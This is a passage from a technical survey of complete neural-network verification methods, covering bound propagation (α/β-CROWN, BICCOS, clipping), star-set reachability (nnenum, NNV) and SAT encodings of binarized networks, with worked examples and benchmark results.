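Unlike interval bounds, CROWN keeps the connection between neurons, by working backwards from the output. To find an upper limit on y, it starts with y as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs and repeats two steps:

1. Replace each unstable ReLU's output with a line in its input z. If the output has a positive weight, use the upper edge of the triangle relaxation, u(z − l)/(u − l). If the weight is negative, use a line that lies below the ReLU.
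2. Replace each z with the weighted sum that defines it, which is a multiplication by that layer's weight matrix.

Stable ReLUs need no relaxation. At the end, only a linear formula c·x + d in the inputs remains. If every input lies within ε of a centre x₀, the formula's maximum is

c·x₀ + d + ε Σ|cᵢ|,

so this step needs no solver either. On the small network, the procedure gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, the same bound as the linear program.

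CROWN needs the bounds l and u for every unstable neuron. The verifier computes them beforehand by applying the same procedure to each hidden neuron, layer by layer from the first.

### Tuning the slopes α

For an unstable ReLU, the lower line a ≥ αz is valid for every α between 0 and 1, and the best α depends on the rest of the network.

Suppose the small network computed ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) instead of the sum. The second ReLU now has a negative weight, so the upper bound is

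z1/2 + 1 − αz2 = (0.5 − α)x1 + (0.5 + α)x2 + 1.

Its maximum over the input box is 3 for α = 1, but 2 for any α up to 0.5, and 2 is the true maximum. A verifier can find a good α by gradient descent, using the same software that computes gradients for training. Each step moves α in the direction that lowers the bound, then clips α to the interval [0, 1]. Every α in the interval gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time. This version of the method is called α-CROWN.

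The limits on hidden neurons depend on their own slopes, and tuning these slopes as well can give a tighter bound than a linear program with fixed limits. However, the number of slopes then grows with the square of the layer width. Wang and colleagues reduce this number by sharing slopes among the neurons of a layer.

### The multipliers β

After a split, CROWN can replace the split ReLU with its exact linear piece. But it doesn't use the split constraint, z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0, to restrict the inputs. The last step still maximises over the whole input box, including inputs that violate the constraint.

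Take the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0, where the first ReLU is inactive, and suppose the quantity to bound is x1 + 0.5·x2. Its maximum over the box is 1.5, at (1, 1), but that point violates the split. β-CROWN subtracts β(x1 + x2), where β is zero or positive, and maximises

(1 − β)x1 + (0.5 − β)x2

over the box. The maximum is |1 − β| + |0.5 − β|:

| β | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
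| 2 | 2.5 |

The true maximum in this case is 0.5, at (1, −1), so any β from 0.5 to 1 gives the exact answer. A poor choice such as β = 2 gives a loose bound, but it is still valid. For every input in the case, x1 + x2 is at most zero, so subtracting β(x1 + x2) never lowers the expression. An upper limit on the new expression is therefore also an upper limit on the old one. For a split of the form z ≥ 0, the verifier adds βz instead.

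In a deeper network, the verifier adds the β term when the backward pass reaches the split neuron, then carries it back to the inputs with the other terms, so an existing CROWN program needs only a small change. The verifier tunes α and β together by gradient steps. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed limits on the hidden neurons, the best α and β give the optimum of the linear program with all the split constraints, so β-CROWN can match that optimum without solving the linear program.

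This is also why the search is complete. Once every unstable ReLU in a case has a fixed state, no relaxation remains and only β is left to tune. Maximizing the bound over β is then a convex problem with no poor local optima, so gradient steps converge to the exact maximum if a line search chooses the step size.

Some cases contain no network inputs, and the verifier can use β to detect these too. Troxell and colleagues' paired neurons, with inputs w·x + b₁ and −w·x + b₂, cannot both be inactive because b₁ + b₂ is positive. When the search makes both inactive, subtracting β times each neuron's input lowers the bound by β(b₁ + b₂). The bound falls without limit as β grows, so the verifier closes the case. Plain CROWN cannot detect such contradictions, so Fast-and-Complete, an earlier GPU verifier that used CROWN without β, still needed a linear-programming solver to be complete.

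### Thousands of cases at once

Each case has its own row of coefficients in the backward pass. The verifier can stack the rows into one matrix, so a single multiplication moves the whole batch back one layer. In each round, it takes n cases from the list, splits each in two, bounds all 2n new cases together and puts the unresolved ones back on the list.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three small CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 robustness queries each and a limit of one hour per query. They used batches of 1,024 cases. The table gives the average time, the average number of branches and the share of queries that timed out:

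| Bounds (branching rule) | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs (BaBSR) | 2,368 s; 1,021; 36% | 2,871 s; 813; 49% | 2,751 s; 401; 39% |
| Fast-and-Complete | 695 s; 119,523; 17% | 496 s; 80,520; 9% | 106 s; 2,455; 1% |
| β-CROWN (BaBSR) | 226 s; 509,609; 6% | 118 s; 217,691; 3% | 6.1 s; 205; 0% |
| β-CROWN (FSB) | 118 s; 208,018; 3% | 78 s; 116,913; 2% | 5.7 s; 41; 0% |

On the base network with the BaBSR branching rule, linear programming took about 2.3 seconds per branch and β-CROWN took about 0.0004 seconds. β-CROWN explored 500 times as many branches in a tenth of the time.

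Wang and colleagues report an overall speedup of up to three orders of magnitude over linear programming. The averages in the table imply a factor of 20 to 480, but because of the one-hour limit, they don't show how long the linear-programming runs would have taken. The times for the older methods also come from their developers, so differences in hardware affect the comparison.

The GPU accounts for only part of the speedup. On a single CPU core, β-CROWN averaged 249 seconds on the base network and 47 seconds on the deep one, both far below the linear-programming times. The GPU made it about twice as fast on the base network and eight times as fast on the deep one. Wang and colleagues expected a larger speedup on bigger networks, where there is more work to run in parallel.

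On the base network, tuning only α gave an average time of 234 seconds, tuning only β gave 174, and tuning both gave 140. Also tuning the hidden neurons' limits reduced the average to 118. On the deep network, tuning those limits cut the number of branches from 100 to 41 but raised the time from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds, because the queries were already easy.

That result comes from a version that tuned the limits on the hidden neurons only once, before the search. Recomputing them for every case would have tightened the bounds further, but Wang and colleagues found it too slow, so after a split they update only the split neuron's limits.

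Memory also limits how many cases can be bounded at once. Wang and colleagues used a GPU with 24 GB, which allowed batches of 4,096 cases for some small CIFAR-10 networks, but only 256 for a larger convolutional network and 8 for a residual network. Such small batches lose much of the advantage of parallel bounding. The list of open cases also takes up memory, and the algorithm stops if the list exceeds a set length.

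### Bounding several neurons together

A verifier can also spend more time on each case, which may reduce the number of cases it needs. At the extreme, it computes one very tight relaxation and doesn't split at all. SDP-FO does this with semidefinite programming, which extends linear programming to constraints on matrices. Wang and colleagues compared SDP-FO with β-CROWN, stopped early, on 100 images for each of two networks. β-CROWN got a tighter bound on every image in 3 minutes than SDP-FO did in an average of 178 minutes.

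MN-BaB, the verifier that *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* introduced in 2022, takes a more moderate approach. It adds inequalities that cover several ReLUs in a layer and gives each inequality a multiplier γ ≥ 0, which works like β. For the small network, a joint relaxation can include the inequality a1 + a2 ≤ 2. Subtracting γ(a1 + a2 − 2) from y = a1 + a2 gives

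y ≤ (1 − γ)(a1 + a2) + 2γ.

The triangle relaxation limits a1 + a2 to 3, so the bound is 3 for γ = 0, 2.5 for γ = 0.5 and 2 for γ = 1. The last value is exact, and the verifier reaches it without splitting.

The multipliers also guide branching. A large γ means the final bound depends heavily on that inequality, so MN-BaB prioritizes the neurons in it. A second rule adjusts each neuron's expected improvement for the computing time its split would require.

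The paper reports that MN-BaB raised certified accuracy, the share of images with a robustness proof, by up to 28% on challenging networks. It argues that a single split achieves little in a network with many unstable neurons, so better bounds matter more there. On smaller networks, the benefit did not justify the extra computation. In a comparison by Zhou, Brix and colleagues, MN-BaB verified 35.0% of images on one CIFAR-10 network at 140 seconds per image, while β-CROWN verified 42.5% at under 5 seconds per image. The MN-BaB figures came from an earlier publication, which used a time limit three times as long.

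In 2026, Shmuel and Katz used joint inequalities for only two or three neurons, an approach they call partial multi-neuron relaxation. With d neurons, their method considers 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. It chooses the neurons using a score adapted from a branching rule. To tighten an inequality, it computes a bound for every combination of the neurons' states and keeps the loosest, which holds for all of them.

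They added this step to Marabou, which runs on CPUs, and used it only before the search because repeating it for every case would take too long. Marabou solved 202 of 344 robustness queries without the step and 301 with it. A version that bounded nearly all neurons in small groups solved only 94, mostly because it ran out of time. But on one network, which contains multiplication and softmax layers, this fuller version solved all 36 queries in an average of 6,485 seconds, while the partial version solved 29 in an average of 54 seconds. Even the partial version slowed Marabou down on many easy queries.

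### Cutting planes from a MILP solver or from closed cases

GCP-CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, adds cutting planes to bound propagation. These inequalities can involve any neuron's input, its output or its binary variable d from the MILP encoding. A MILP solver, CPLEX, generates the cuts while the verifier runs, and the GPU applies them, again with one multiplier per inequality. This works well on small networks, but on the large ones where CPLEX could not finish the first linear program, GCP-CROWN had no cuts to apply.

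BICCOS, the method that Zhou, Brix and colleagues introduced, gets its cuts from cases that the search has already closed. Suppose a case closes with ReLUs 1 and 3 both inactive. Every counterexample must then satisfy d1 + d3 ≥ 1. For a closed case with a set P of active ReLUs and a set N of inactive ones, the cut is

Σ_{i in P} dᵢ − Σ_{i in N} dᵢ ≤ |P| − 1.

Such a cut may remove real inputs, but only ones that the verifier has already proved safe. It contains the same information as a learned clause in an SMT solver. Because it is a linear inequality, it can also tighten the bound where the search has not yet split on either ReLU.

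Like a learned clause, a cut usually has to be shortened before it helps elsewhere in the same search tree. BICCOS drops the splits that seem to have contributed least, which gives a larger subproblem, and computes bounds for it. If the bounds verify this subproblem too, BICCOS keeps the shorter cut.

For example, in the small network with the property y ≤ 2.5, the case with both ReLUs inactive gives the cut d1 + d2 ≥ 1. The relaxed solution from the MILP section has d1 = d2 = 0.75, so it satisfies this cut and the bound stays at 3. If BICCOS drops the second split, the case still closes with a bound of 2, and the cut becomes d1 ≥ 1, which the relaxed solution violates. By symmetry, BICCOS can also obtain d2 ≥ 1, and with both cuts the bound falls to 2.

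BICCOS also explores several shallow trees before the main search, each with different first splits. A cut from one tree is valid in all the others and is more likely to be new there. After a short time, it keeps only the tree it has expanded most often. It also explores cases with few splits first, since they give shorter cuts.

The table gives the average number of cases for queries that needed branching, with the share of images verified in brackets. The BICCOS column shows its default setting, which adds cuts from the MILP solver on smaller networks.

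| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 63,810 (45.5%) | 28,559 (48.5%) | 9,903 (49.0%) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 1,566 (51.0%) | 18,271 (54.5%) | 10,060 (56.0%) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 18,106 (47.5%) | 17,310 (49.0%) | 12,783 (54.5%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,886 (59.5%) | 1,884 (59.5%) | 1,216 (62.5%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 907 (67.5%) | 809 (67.0%) | 874 (70.0%) |

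BICCOS verified the most images on every network, but it did not always need fewer cases. The increase on CNN-A-Mix-4 may be partly because the averages cover only verified queries, and BICCOS verified some, probably harder ones, that β-CROWN could not. The extra steps also take time, about 2 to 10 seconds for the shallow trees and 3 to 20 seconds for shortening cuts on hard queries. Under a very short time limit, the cuts may not save enough time to make up for this.

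### Clipping away inputs that are already safe

The methods so far mostly leave the hidden neurons' limits as they were at the start of the search, because recomputing them is slow. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, where repeating the full backward pass for all limits can take 10 seconds per case. The verifier has already stored a linear formula for each neuron, and evaluating those formulas over a smaller input box takes only 0.3 seconds. Clip-and-Verify finds the smaller box using linear inequalities that the verifier has already computed and would otherwise discard.

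Some inequalities come from bounds that are too loose to prove the property throughout a case. For the small network, CROWN gives y ≤ x1 + 2. This doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5 everywhere, but it does wherever x1 ≤ 0.5. The verifier can therefore "clip" the box to 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1. Recomputing the limits of z1 and z2 on the smaller box gives y ≤ 2.4, which finishes the proof without a split. In the first section, Ehlers's solver reached the same conclusion by linear programming, whereas clipping needs only a short formula for each input. Other inequalities come from ReLU splits, each of which implies a linear inequality on the inputs.

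This "relaxed" form of clipping is limited because the new region must remain a box. The split x1 + x2 ≤ 0 removes half of the small network's input square, but the smallest box around the remaining triangle is the original square. "Complete" clipping applies the inequality directly to a neuron's linear formula. With one inequality, this is the β problem from before. The function |1 − β| + |0.5 − β| changes slope only at β = 0.5 and β = 1, so the verifier can sort these points and find the minimum exactly, without gradient steps. With several inequalities, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time. This method took 0.0028 seconds per round, about 880 times faster than Gurobi, with similar accuracy. It is still too slow to use on every neuron in a large network, so the verifier applies it only to those that score highest under the BaBSR rule.

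Zhou, Chavez and colleagues added both forms to α,β-CROWN. These are the total numbers of cases on three benchmarks where the verifier splits input ranges, with total times in brackets:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (stability of neural controllers) | 142,293,985 (115 s) | 66,412,652 (98 s) | 5,334,421 (84 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 (281 s) | 2,557,715 (150 s) | 1,533,068 (169 s) |
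| nn4sys (networks in computer systems) | 4,440,252 (1,581 s) | 2,300,894 (1,166 s) | 2,141,288 (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the cases on lsnc but cut the running time by only 27%, because each case took longer. On nn4sys it halved the number of cases but took 80% longer than no clipping. Relaxed clipping was faster than the original verifier on all three benchmarks.

Clipping also helps when the verifier splits on ReLUs. Adding it to BICCOS raised the number of verified queries from 121 to 131 on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 138 to 144 on Tiny ImageNet. On a small vision transformer, which α,β-CROWN can split with an extension called GenBaB, clipping raised the share of verified images only from 59% to 61% but halved the average time.

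The benefit of complete clipping was clearest on very long searches. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues tried to prove that neural controllers would stabilise a simulated drone from a large range of starting states, with a limit of three days per task. Without clipping, the verifier timed out. Relaxed clipping finished the first task in 58 hours after examining 2.6 billion cases, and complete clipping finished it in 22 hours after examining 1.1 billion. On a second task with a larger range of starting states, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

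## Computing the exact set of outputs

Reachability analysis passes the whole input set through the network, layer by layer, to compute every output the network can produce from it. The verifier then checks whether any of these outputs is unsafe. Branch-and-bound instead searches for one violation and drops each case as soon as a bound rules out a violation there.

### Cutting up the input set

A linear layer maps a polytope to another polytope. An unstable ReLU cuts the polytope in two. It leaves the active part unchanged and sets one coordinate of the inactive part to zero, which flattens that part. Both parts are still polytopes, so the exact output set is a union of polytopes. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) uses this fact to compute exact output sets, and Liu and colleagues include the method in their survey as ExactReach.

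In the small network, the first layer turns the input square into a diamond in the plane of z1 and z2, with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). ReLU 1 keeps the right half of the diamond and flattens the left half onto the line z1 = 0. ReLU 2 then cuts both pieces again, which gives one set for each activation pattern:

| ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | Corners of the input region | Values of (a1, a2) | y | Range of y |
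|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | triangle (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) | 2x1 | [0, 2] |
| active | inactive | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) | x1 + x2 | [0, 2] |
| inactive | active | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) | x1 − x2 | [0, 2] |
| inactive | inactive | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | point (0, 0) | 0 | {0} |

The exact output set is [0, 2]. This proves y ≤ 2.5 and answers any other question about the range of y on this input square.

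The two segments and the point lie on the edge of the triangle, so they add no new outputs. But each comes from a different part of the input square, so the verifier needs all four sets to trace an output back to every input that produces it.

### Star sets

The speed of this method depends on how the verifier stores a polytope. If it stores a list of inequalities, a cut only adds one more to the list. But Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) note in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that there is no known efficient way to apply a general linear map to such a list in high dimensions. The usual method converts the inequalities to corners and back, and a box of 784 pixel ranges has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

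A star set avoids this conversion. It consists of a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁, …, αₘ:

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Pα ≤ q }.

A linear layer x ↦ Wx + b changes the centre to Wc + b and each basis vector to Wvᵢ, but leaves the constraints alone. A cut h·x ≤ g does the opposite. It keeps the centre and the basis vectors and adds one constraint on the coefficients:

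(h·v₁)α₁ + … + (h·vₘ)αₘ ≤ g − h·c.

Both operations are exact and need only matrix arithmetic. The number of coefficients doesn't grow, so a star for an ACAS Xu network has five coefficients even in a layer of 50 neurons. Finding a neuron's range takes more computation because the verifier has to solve linear programs over the coefficients.

For the small network, the first star has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1, so the coefficients equal the inputs x1 and x2. The first layer changes the basis vectors to (1, 1) and (1, −1). For the part where ReLU 1 is inactive, the verifier adds the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 and sets the first entry of each basis vector to zero, which gives (0, 1) and (0, −1). The coefficients still equal x1 and x2, so the constraints describe exactly which inputs lead to this set.

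### The exact algorithm on ACAS Xu

In 2019, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, built an exact verifier on star sets. For each layer, it does the following:

1. Apply the layer's weights and biases to every star.
2. Compute the range of each neuron over each star.
3. Leave the star unchanged for an active neuron, set the coordinate to zero for an inactive one, and cut the star in two for an unstable one.

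The stars don't depend on one another, so separate processor cores can handle them. Tran and colleagues tested the method on 17 ACAS Xu queries whose properties hold. These are four of the results, including those of a faster version that keeps only one relaxed star:

| Query | Reluplex | Polytopes | Exact stars | One relaxed star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1, network 1-1 | 5,986 s | timeout | 1,481 s | 14 s |
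| Property 2, network 5-1 | 1,097 s | timeout | 18 s | unknown, 6 s |
| Property 3, network 2-8 | 653 s | 1,153 s | 31 s | 7 s |
| Property 3, network 5-7 | 42 s | 275 s | 8 s | 6 s |

Exact stars were on average more than 70 times as fast as polytopes and about 19 times as fast as Reluplex. Exact stars and polytopes both ran on 90 cores, so the speedup over polytopes comes from the new representation. The speedup over Reluplex comes mostly from parallel computing. On a single core, exact stars took 790 seconds for the third query in the table, slightly longer than Reluplex.

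The relaxed version applies the triangle relaxation to each unstable neuron instead of cutting the star. This adds one coefficient and three constraints per unstable neuron, but the number of stars stays at one. On one core, this version proved 14 of the 17 properties and took 5 to 14 seconds per query.

Image classifiers were much harder for the exact method. On a digit classifier with 140 neurons, it proved robustness to changes of up to 0.0058 per pixel, compared with 0.0048 for the relaxed star, but it ran out of memory for larger changes. On four classifiers with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it timed out after one hour.

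### Images and convolutions

An ImageStar is a star set whose centre and basis vectors are images. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) uses ImageStars to verify convolutional networks. A convolution is linear, so the verifier can apply its filters to the centre and to each basis image, adding the bias only to the centre. This avoids writing the convolution as a matrix. For a single 3×3 filter that maps a 28×28 image to another 28×28 image, that matrix would have 614,656 entries, almost all zero.

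The ReLU step still goes through the image pixel by pixel, so a layer with N pixels can split one ImageStar into as many as 2ᴺ. The paper therefore also gives a relaxed version that adds coefficients instead of splitting the set. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) adapts the star method to other piecewise-linear activations. If an activation has three linear pieces, one neuron can split a set into three.

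### nnenum: following one path at a time

Bak and colleagues made the exact method faster by changing how it enumerates paths, which are the activation patterns that allowed inputs can produce. The original method uses breadth-first search, which finishes a layer for all stars before starting the next. Depth-first search follows one star to the output before returning to the others. With a limit of ten minutes per query, depth-first search solved about 120 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and breadth-first search solved about 90. Most of the gain came from sat queries, because depth-first search often reaches an unsafe output sooner. It also stores fewer unfinished stars.

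Another improvement uses zonotopes, which are star sets whose only constraints are −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1. The largest value of a coordinate is then its value at the centre plus the sum of the absolute values of its entries in the basis vectors, which can be computed without a linear program. A zonotope cannot represent most cuts exactly, but a zonotope that encloses the star gives bounds quickly. The verifier then solves linear programs only for neurons that these bounds don't prove stable.

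With all their improvements, Bak and colleagues solved each of the 180 queries on a laptop in under ten minutes, which no earlier method had done. Their verifier was sometimes more than 100 times as fast as the original implementation.

Even with these changes, the algorithm must explore every path. The tool *nnenum* (2021) avoids many of them by mixing exact sets with relaxations. Before it cuts a star, it pushes a relaxed version through the rest of the network. If the relaxed outputs are all safe, nnenum drops the star and every path that would come from it. Otherwise, it cuts the star and repeats the check on each part.

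For the small network and the property y ≤ 2.5, the relaxed bound is tight enough to prove it where ReLU 1 is inactive. That part needs no further split, so nnenum finishes with three sets instead of four. This is a form of branch-and-bound that splits ReLUs in the order they appear in the network. It is still complete, but it only determines whether the property holds, because it never computes the exact outputs of the sets it drops.

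### Finding every violating input

The verifier can use the full output set to find every counterexample. It intersects each output star with the unsafe region, which adds constraints on the coefficients, and then applies these constraints to the original input star.

Take the false property y ≤ 1.5 for the small network. Most verifiers would return one counterexample, such as (1, 0). The four output sets give three violating regions:

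- x1 > 0.75, where both ReLUs are active
- x1 + x2 > 1.5, where only ReLU 1 is active
- x1 − x2 > 1.5, where only ReLU 2 is active.

Tran and colleagues did the same for an ACAS Xu network that violated a modified version of property 3. The network had 421 output stars, of which 60 reached the unsafe region. Tracing these back to the input regions that caused the violations took less than a second. Developers can use these input regions to retrain the network, or measure their volume to see how common violations are.

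The output set can also be reused to check other properties over the same inputs. Each extra check adds little time, because building the set took about 95% of the verification time on average.

### Passing sets to a controlled system

When a network controls a machine, its output changes the machine's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. To verify such a system, researchers compute the set of outputs the network can produce from a set of states, then use a model of the machine, called the plant, to compute the set of possible next states, and repeat.

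Star sets are useful here because they preserve the relation between the state and the network's output. Suppose the small network controls a plant in which the next value of x1 is x1 − y/2. Where both ReLUs are active, y = 2x1, so the next value is 0. A verifier that passed on only the ranges 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 2 would compute a range of −1 to 1 for the next value.

In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) applied star sets to an emergency braking system with a learned controller. They found the entire region of starting conditions from which the system was safe, while a polytope-based method could not prove safety.

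Exact sets are hard to maintain over many steps. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruise-control benchmark in which the network acts every 0.1 seconds and the car must keep a safe distance for five seconds. If each of the 50 steps split every set in two, there would be about 10¹⁵ sets at the end. The plant is also nonlinear, so it doesn't map polytopes to polytopes. All four tools in that competition therefore used sets that enclose the true states but may be larger.

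### The number of sets

Even for a single run of a network, the exact method can need one set for every activation pattern. Usually only a small share of the patterns occur. For example, a network with 300 ReLUs produced 421 stars. But the method has to build a set for every pattern that occurs, even if the property is easy to prove. For the small network, interval bounds prove y ≤ 5 without any splits, while the exact method builds four sets.

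The verifier NNV, from Vanderbilt University, offers both exact and relaxed star sets. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, compared the two modes on 20 ACAS Xu queries for each of two properties, with a limit of 900 seconds per query:

| Property | Mode | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | exact | 8 | 3 | 9 timeouts | 58 s |
| 3 | relaxed | 10 | 3 | 7 unknown | 0.7 s |
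| 4 | exact | 9 | 3 | 8 timeouts | 84 s |
| 4 | relaxed | 9 | 3 | 8 unknown | 0.9 s |

The relaxed mode proved at least as many properties as the exact mode in about a hundredth of the time. The real difference in time is larger because the exact mode's mean times exclude timeouts. Nine timeouts alone would have raised the mean for property 3 above 400 seconds.

### NNV, n2v and nnenum in 2026

According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV at VNN-COMP 2026 usually began by sampling inputs for a counterexample, then tried increasingly tight relaxations, and computed exact sets only as a last resort, where this was feasible. NNV also has a mode that uses conformal prediction to estimate the output set from samples. This mode scales to larger networks, but its guarantee is only probabilistic, so an unsat verdict from it is not a proof.

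The same group entered n2v, a new Python version of NNV that is fully open-source and needs no MATLAB licence. The table compares the three star-based tools with α,β-CROWN on two benchmarks:

| Tool | ACAS Xu, solved out of 186 | SAT ReLU, proved out of 50 unsat queries |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 183 | 3 |
| NNV | 177 | 0 |
| n2v | 118 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 50 |

The star-based tools did far better on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, than on the encoded logic formulas, which have up to 100.

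Among the 13 tools in the main track, NNV came fifth, n2v eighth and nnenum eleventh. The result for nnenum reflects both its speed and the organisers' penalties for 58 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 54 were on the SafeNLP text classifiers, where the penalties cut its score from 8,410 points to 310.

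## Binarized, quantized and smooth-activation networks

The exact methods described so far assume that a network computes with real numbers and has piecewise-linear activation functions. Binarized and quantized networks compute with a limited set of whole numbers, so a verifier can treat every value as a string of bits. Smooth activations, such as the sigmoid, have no linear pieces, and "complete" has to be defined differently for networks that use them.

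### From a binarized neuron to clauses

A binarized network restricts its weights and neuron outputs to −1 and 1, which saves memory and energy on small devices. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, rescales the sum (batch normalisation), and outputs 1 if the result is at least zero and −1 otherwise. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) translates such networks exactly into Boolean formulas for a SAT solver.

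Take a neuron with three inputs and weights 1, 1 and −1. The bias and the rescaling only move the threshold, so suppose the neuron outputs 1 when

x1 + x2 − x3 ≥ 0.3.

The sum is a whole number, so rounding the threshold up to 1 changes nothing. Now let pᵢ be 1 (true) when xᵢ = 1 and 0 (false) when xᵢ = −1, so that xᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1. The condition becomes

2(p1 + p2 − p3) − 1 ≥ 1, or p1 + p2 + (1 − p3) ≥ 2.

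The neuron therefore outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the literals p1, p2 and ¬p3 are true. A condition of the form "at least D of these n literals" is called a cardinality constraint. If v stands for "the neuron outputs 1", six clauses express it:

- If two literals are true, so is v: (¬p1 ∨ ¬p2 ∨ v), (¬p1 ∨ p3 ∨ v), (¬p2 ∨ p3 ∨ v).
- If v is true, every pair of literals contains a true one: (p1 ∨ p2 ∨ ¬v), (p1 ∨ ¬p3 ∨ ¬v), (p2 ∨ ¬p3 ∨ ¬v).

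Listing combinations like this is hopeless for larger neurons. With 100 inputs and D = 50, it would take more than 10²⁹ clauses. Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter instead. It adds a variable r(i, j) that is true when at least j of the first i literals are true, and links these variables by the rule

r(i, j) = r(i−1, j) ∨ (literal i ∧ r(i−1, j−1)).

The last variable, r(100, 50), is the neuron's output. The counter adds only about 5,000 variables. The full query combines the formulas for all neurons, the limits on the inputs and the condition for misclassification. The same encoding can check whether two networks, such as a network and its compressed version, agree on every input.

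Narodytska and colleagues tested digit classifiers with five fully connected layers. The SAT formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. Each test used 200 images, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. When every pixel could change by one grey level, the SAT solver settled 180 queries on ordinary digits, while an integer-programming solver settled 130. Digits on photographic backgrounds became much harder to verify as the allowed change grew. At one grey level the SAT solver settled 191 queries and proved 138 images robust, but at five levels it settled 104 and proved only 3 robust.

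Another approach splits the network into two parts and searches each with its own solver. The first solver generates candidate outputs for the first block of layers, and the second checks whether the remaining layers can misclassify them. If they can't, the second solver identifies which of those outputs rule out a misclassification, and the first solver never generates that combination again. This raised the number of settled queries from 179 to 197 on rotated digits but lowered it from 180 to 171 on ordinary ones.

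### Training binarized networks for the solver

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) changed both the solver and the networks. Its solver, MiniSatCS, handles cardinality constraints directly, without encoding them as clauses or adding counter variables. For each constraint, it keeps a running count of the literals already known to be true or false. In the three-input example, if v is false and p1 is true, the solver immediately concludes that p2 is false and p3 is true. This made verification more than 100 times as fast as with an unmodified SAT solver.

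The training changes had a larger effect. Removing weights makes a network easier to verify, but the usual method, setting all small weights to zero, leaves the convolutional layers dense. Jia and Rinard instead train a separate on-off mask for the weights, which spreads the zeros more evenly. On a small digit classifier, the two methods removed similar shares of the weights overall (81% and 84%), but the share removed from the first layer rose from 16% to 91% with the mask. The average solving time over 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 97.59% to 97.35%.

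Larger networks also needed a penalty on high thresholds in the cardinality constraints. If a neuron's output depends on whether more than three literals are true, the solver can often determine it from the values of a few of them. On a larger digit classifier, the strongest penalty cut the average threshold from 148 to 2.7 and the average solving time from 2,443 to 0.005 seconds. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3% on that classifier and much further on CIFAR-10, from 53.9% to 35.2%.

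Training for robustness was a separate problem, because the usual attacks follow gradients and the sign function's gradient is zero almost everywhere. A CIFAR-10 network with standard training withstood the attack on 22.8% of images, but exact verification found it robust on only 11.1%. Jia and Rinard replaced the sign function's gradient with a smooth substitute, which they adjusted during training to make the attack as strong as possible. They also trained on counterexamples from the verifier. Together, these changes raised verified robustness to 22.6%.

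The table compares the resulting networks with real-valued networks of the same shape, which Xiao and colleagues trained for easy verification and checked with a MILP solver. Each cell gives the binarized network's result first. The timeouts are for the real-valued networks, since the binarized ones had none.

| Task and radius | Proved robust | Ordinary accuracy | Mean time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
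| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.7% / 95.6% | 97.5% / 99.0% | 0.11 s / 157 s | 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.6% / 59.6% | 96.4% / 97.5% | 0.12 s / 204 s | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 30.5% / 41.4% | 47.4% / 61.4% | 0.18 s / 366 s | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.6% / 19.8% | 35.0% / 42.8% | 0.18 s / 422 s | 5.4% |

Across these and a set of smaller networks, verification was 338 to 2,441 times as fast for the binarized networks as for the real-valued ones. Most of the MILP time went into computing bounds and building the program. In the first row, solving the program took only 0.27 seconds, but this was still about 100 times as long as for the binarized network. The binarized networks were measured as more robust in two rows, possibly because of the timeouts. The smaller real-valued networks rarely timed out, and they were more robust than the binarized ones on all four tasks.

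Boolean encodings of different networks are also easy to combine. Jia and Rinard verified a pair of networks that rejects any image on which the two disagree, so an attack has to make both give the same wrong answer. Attacks existed for 17.2% of digits against the pair and 22.4% against the better network alone. Boolean encodings also allow counterexamples to be counted, which a later section covers.

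### Why a proof may not survive quantization

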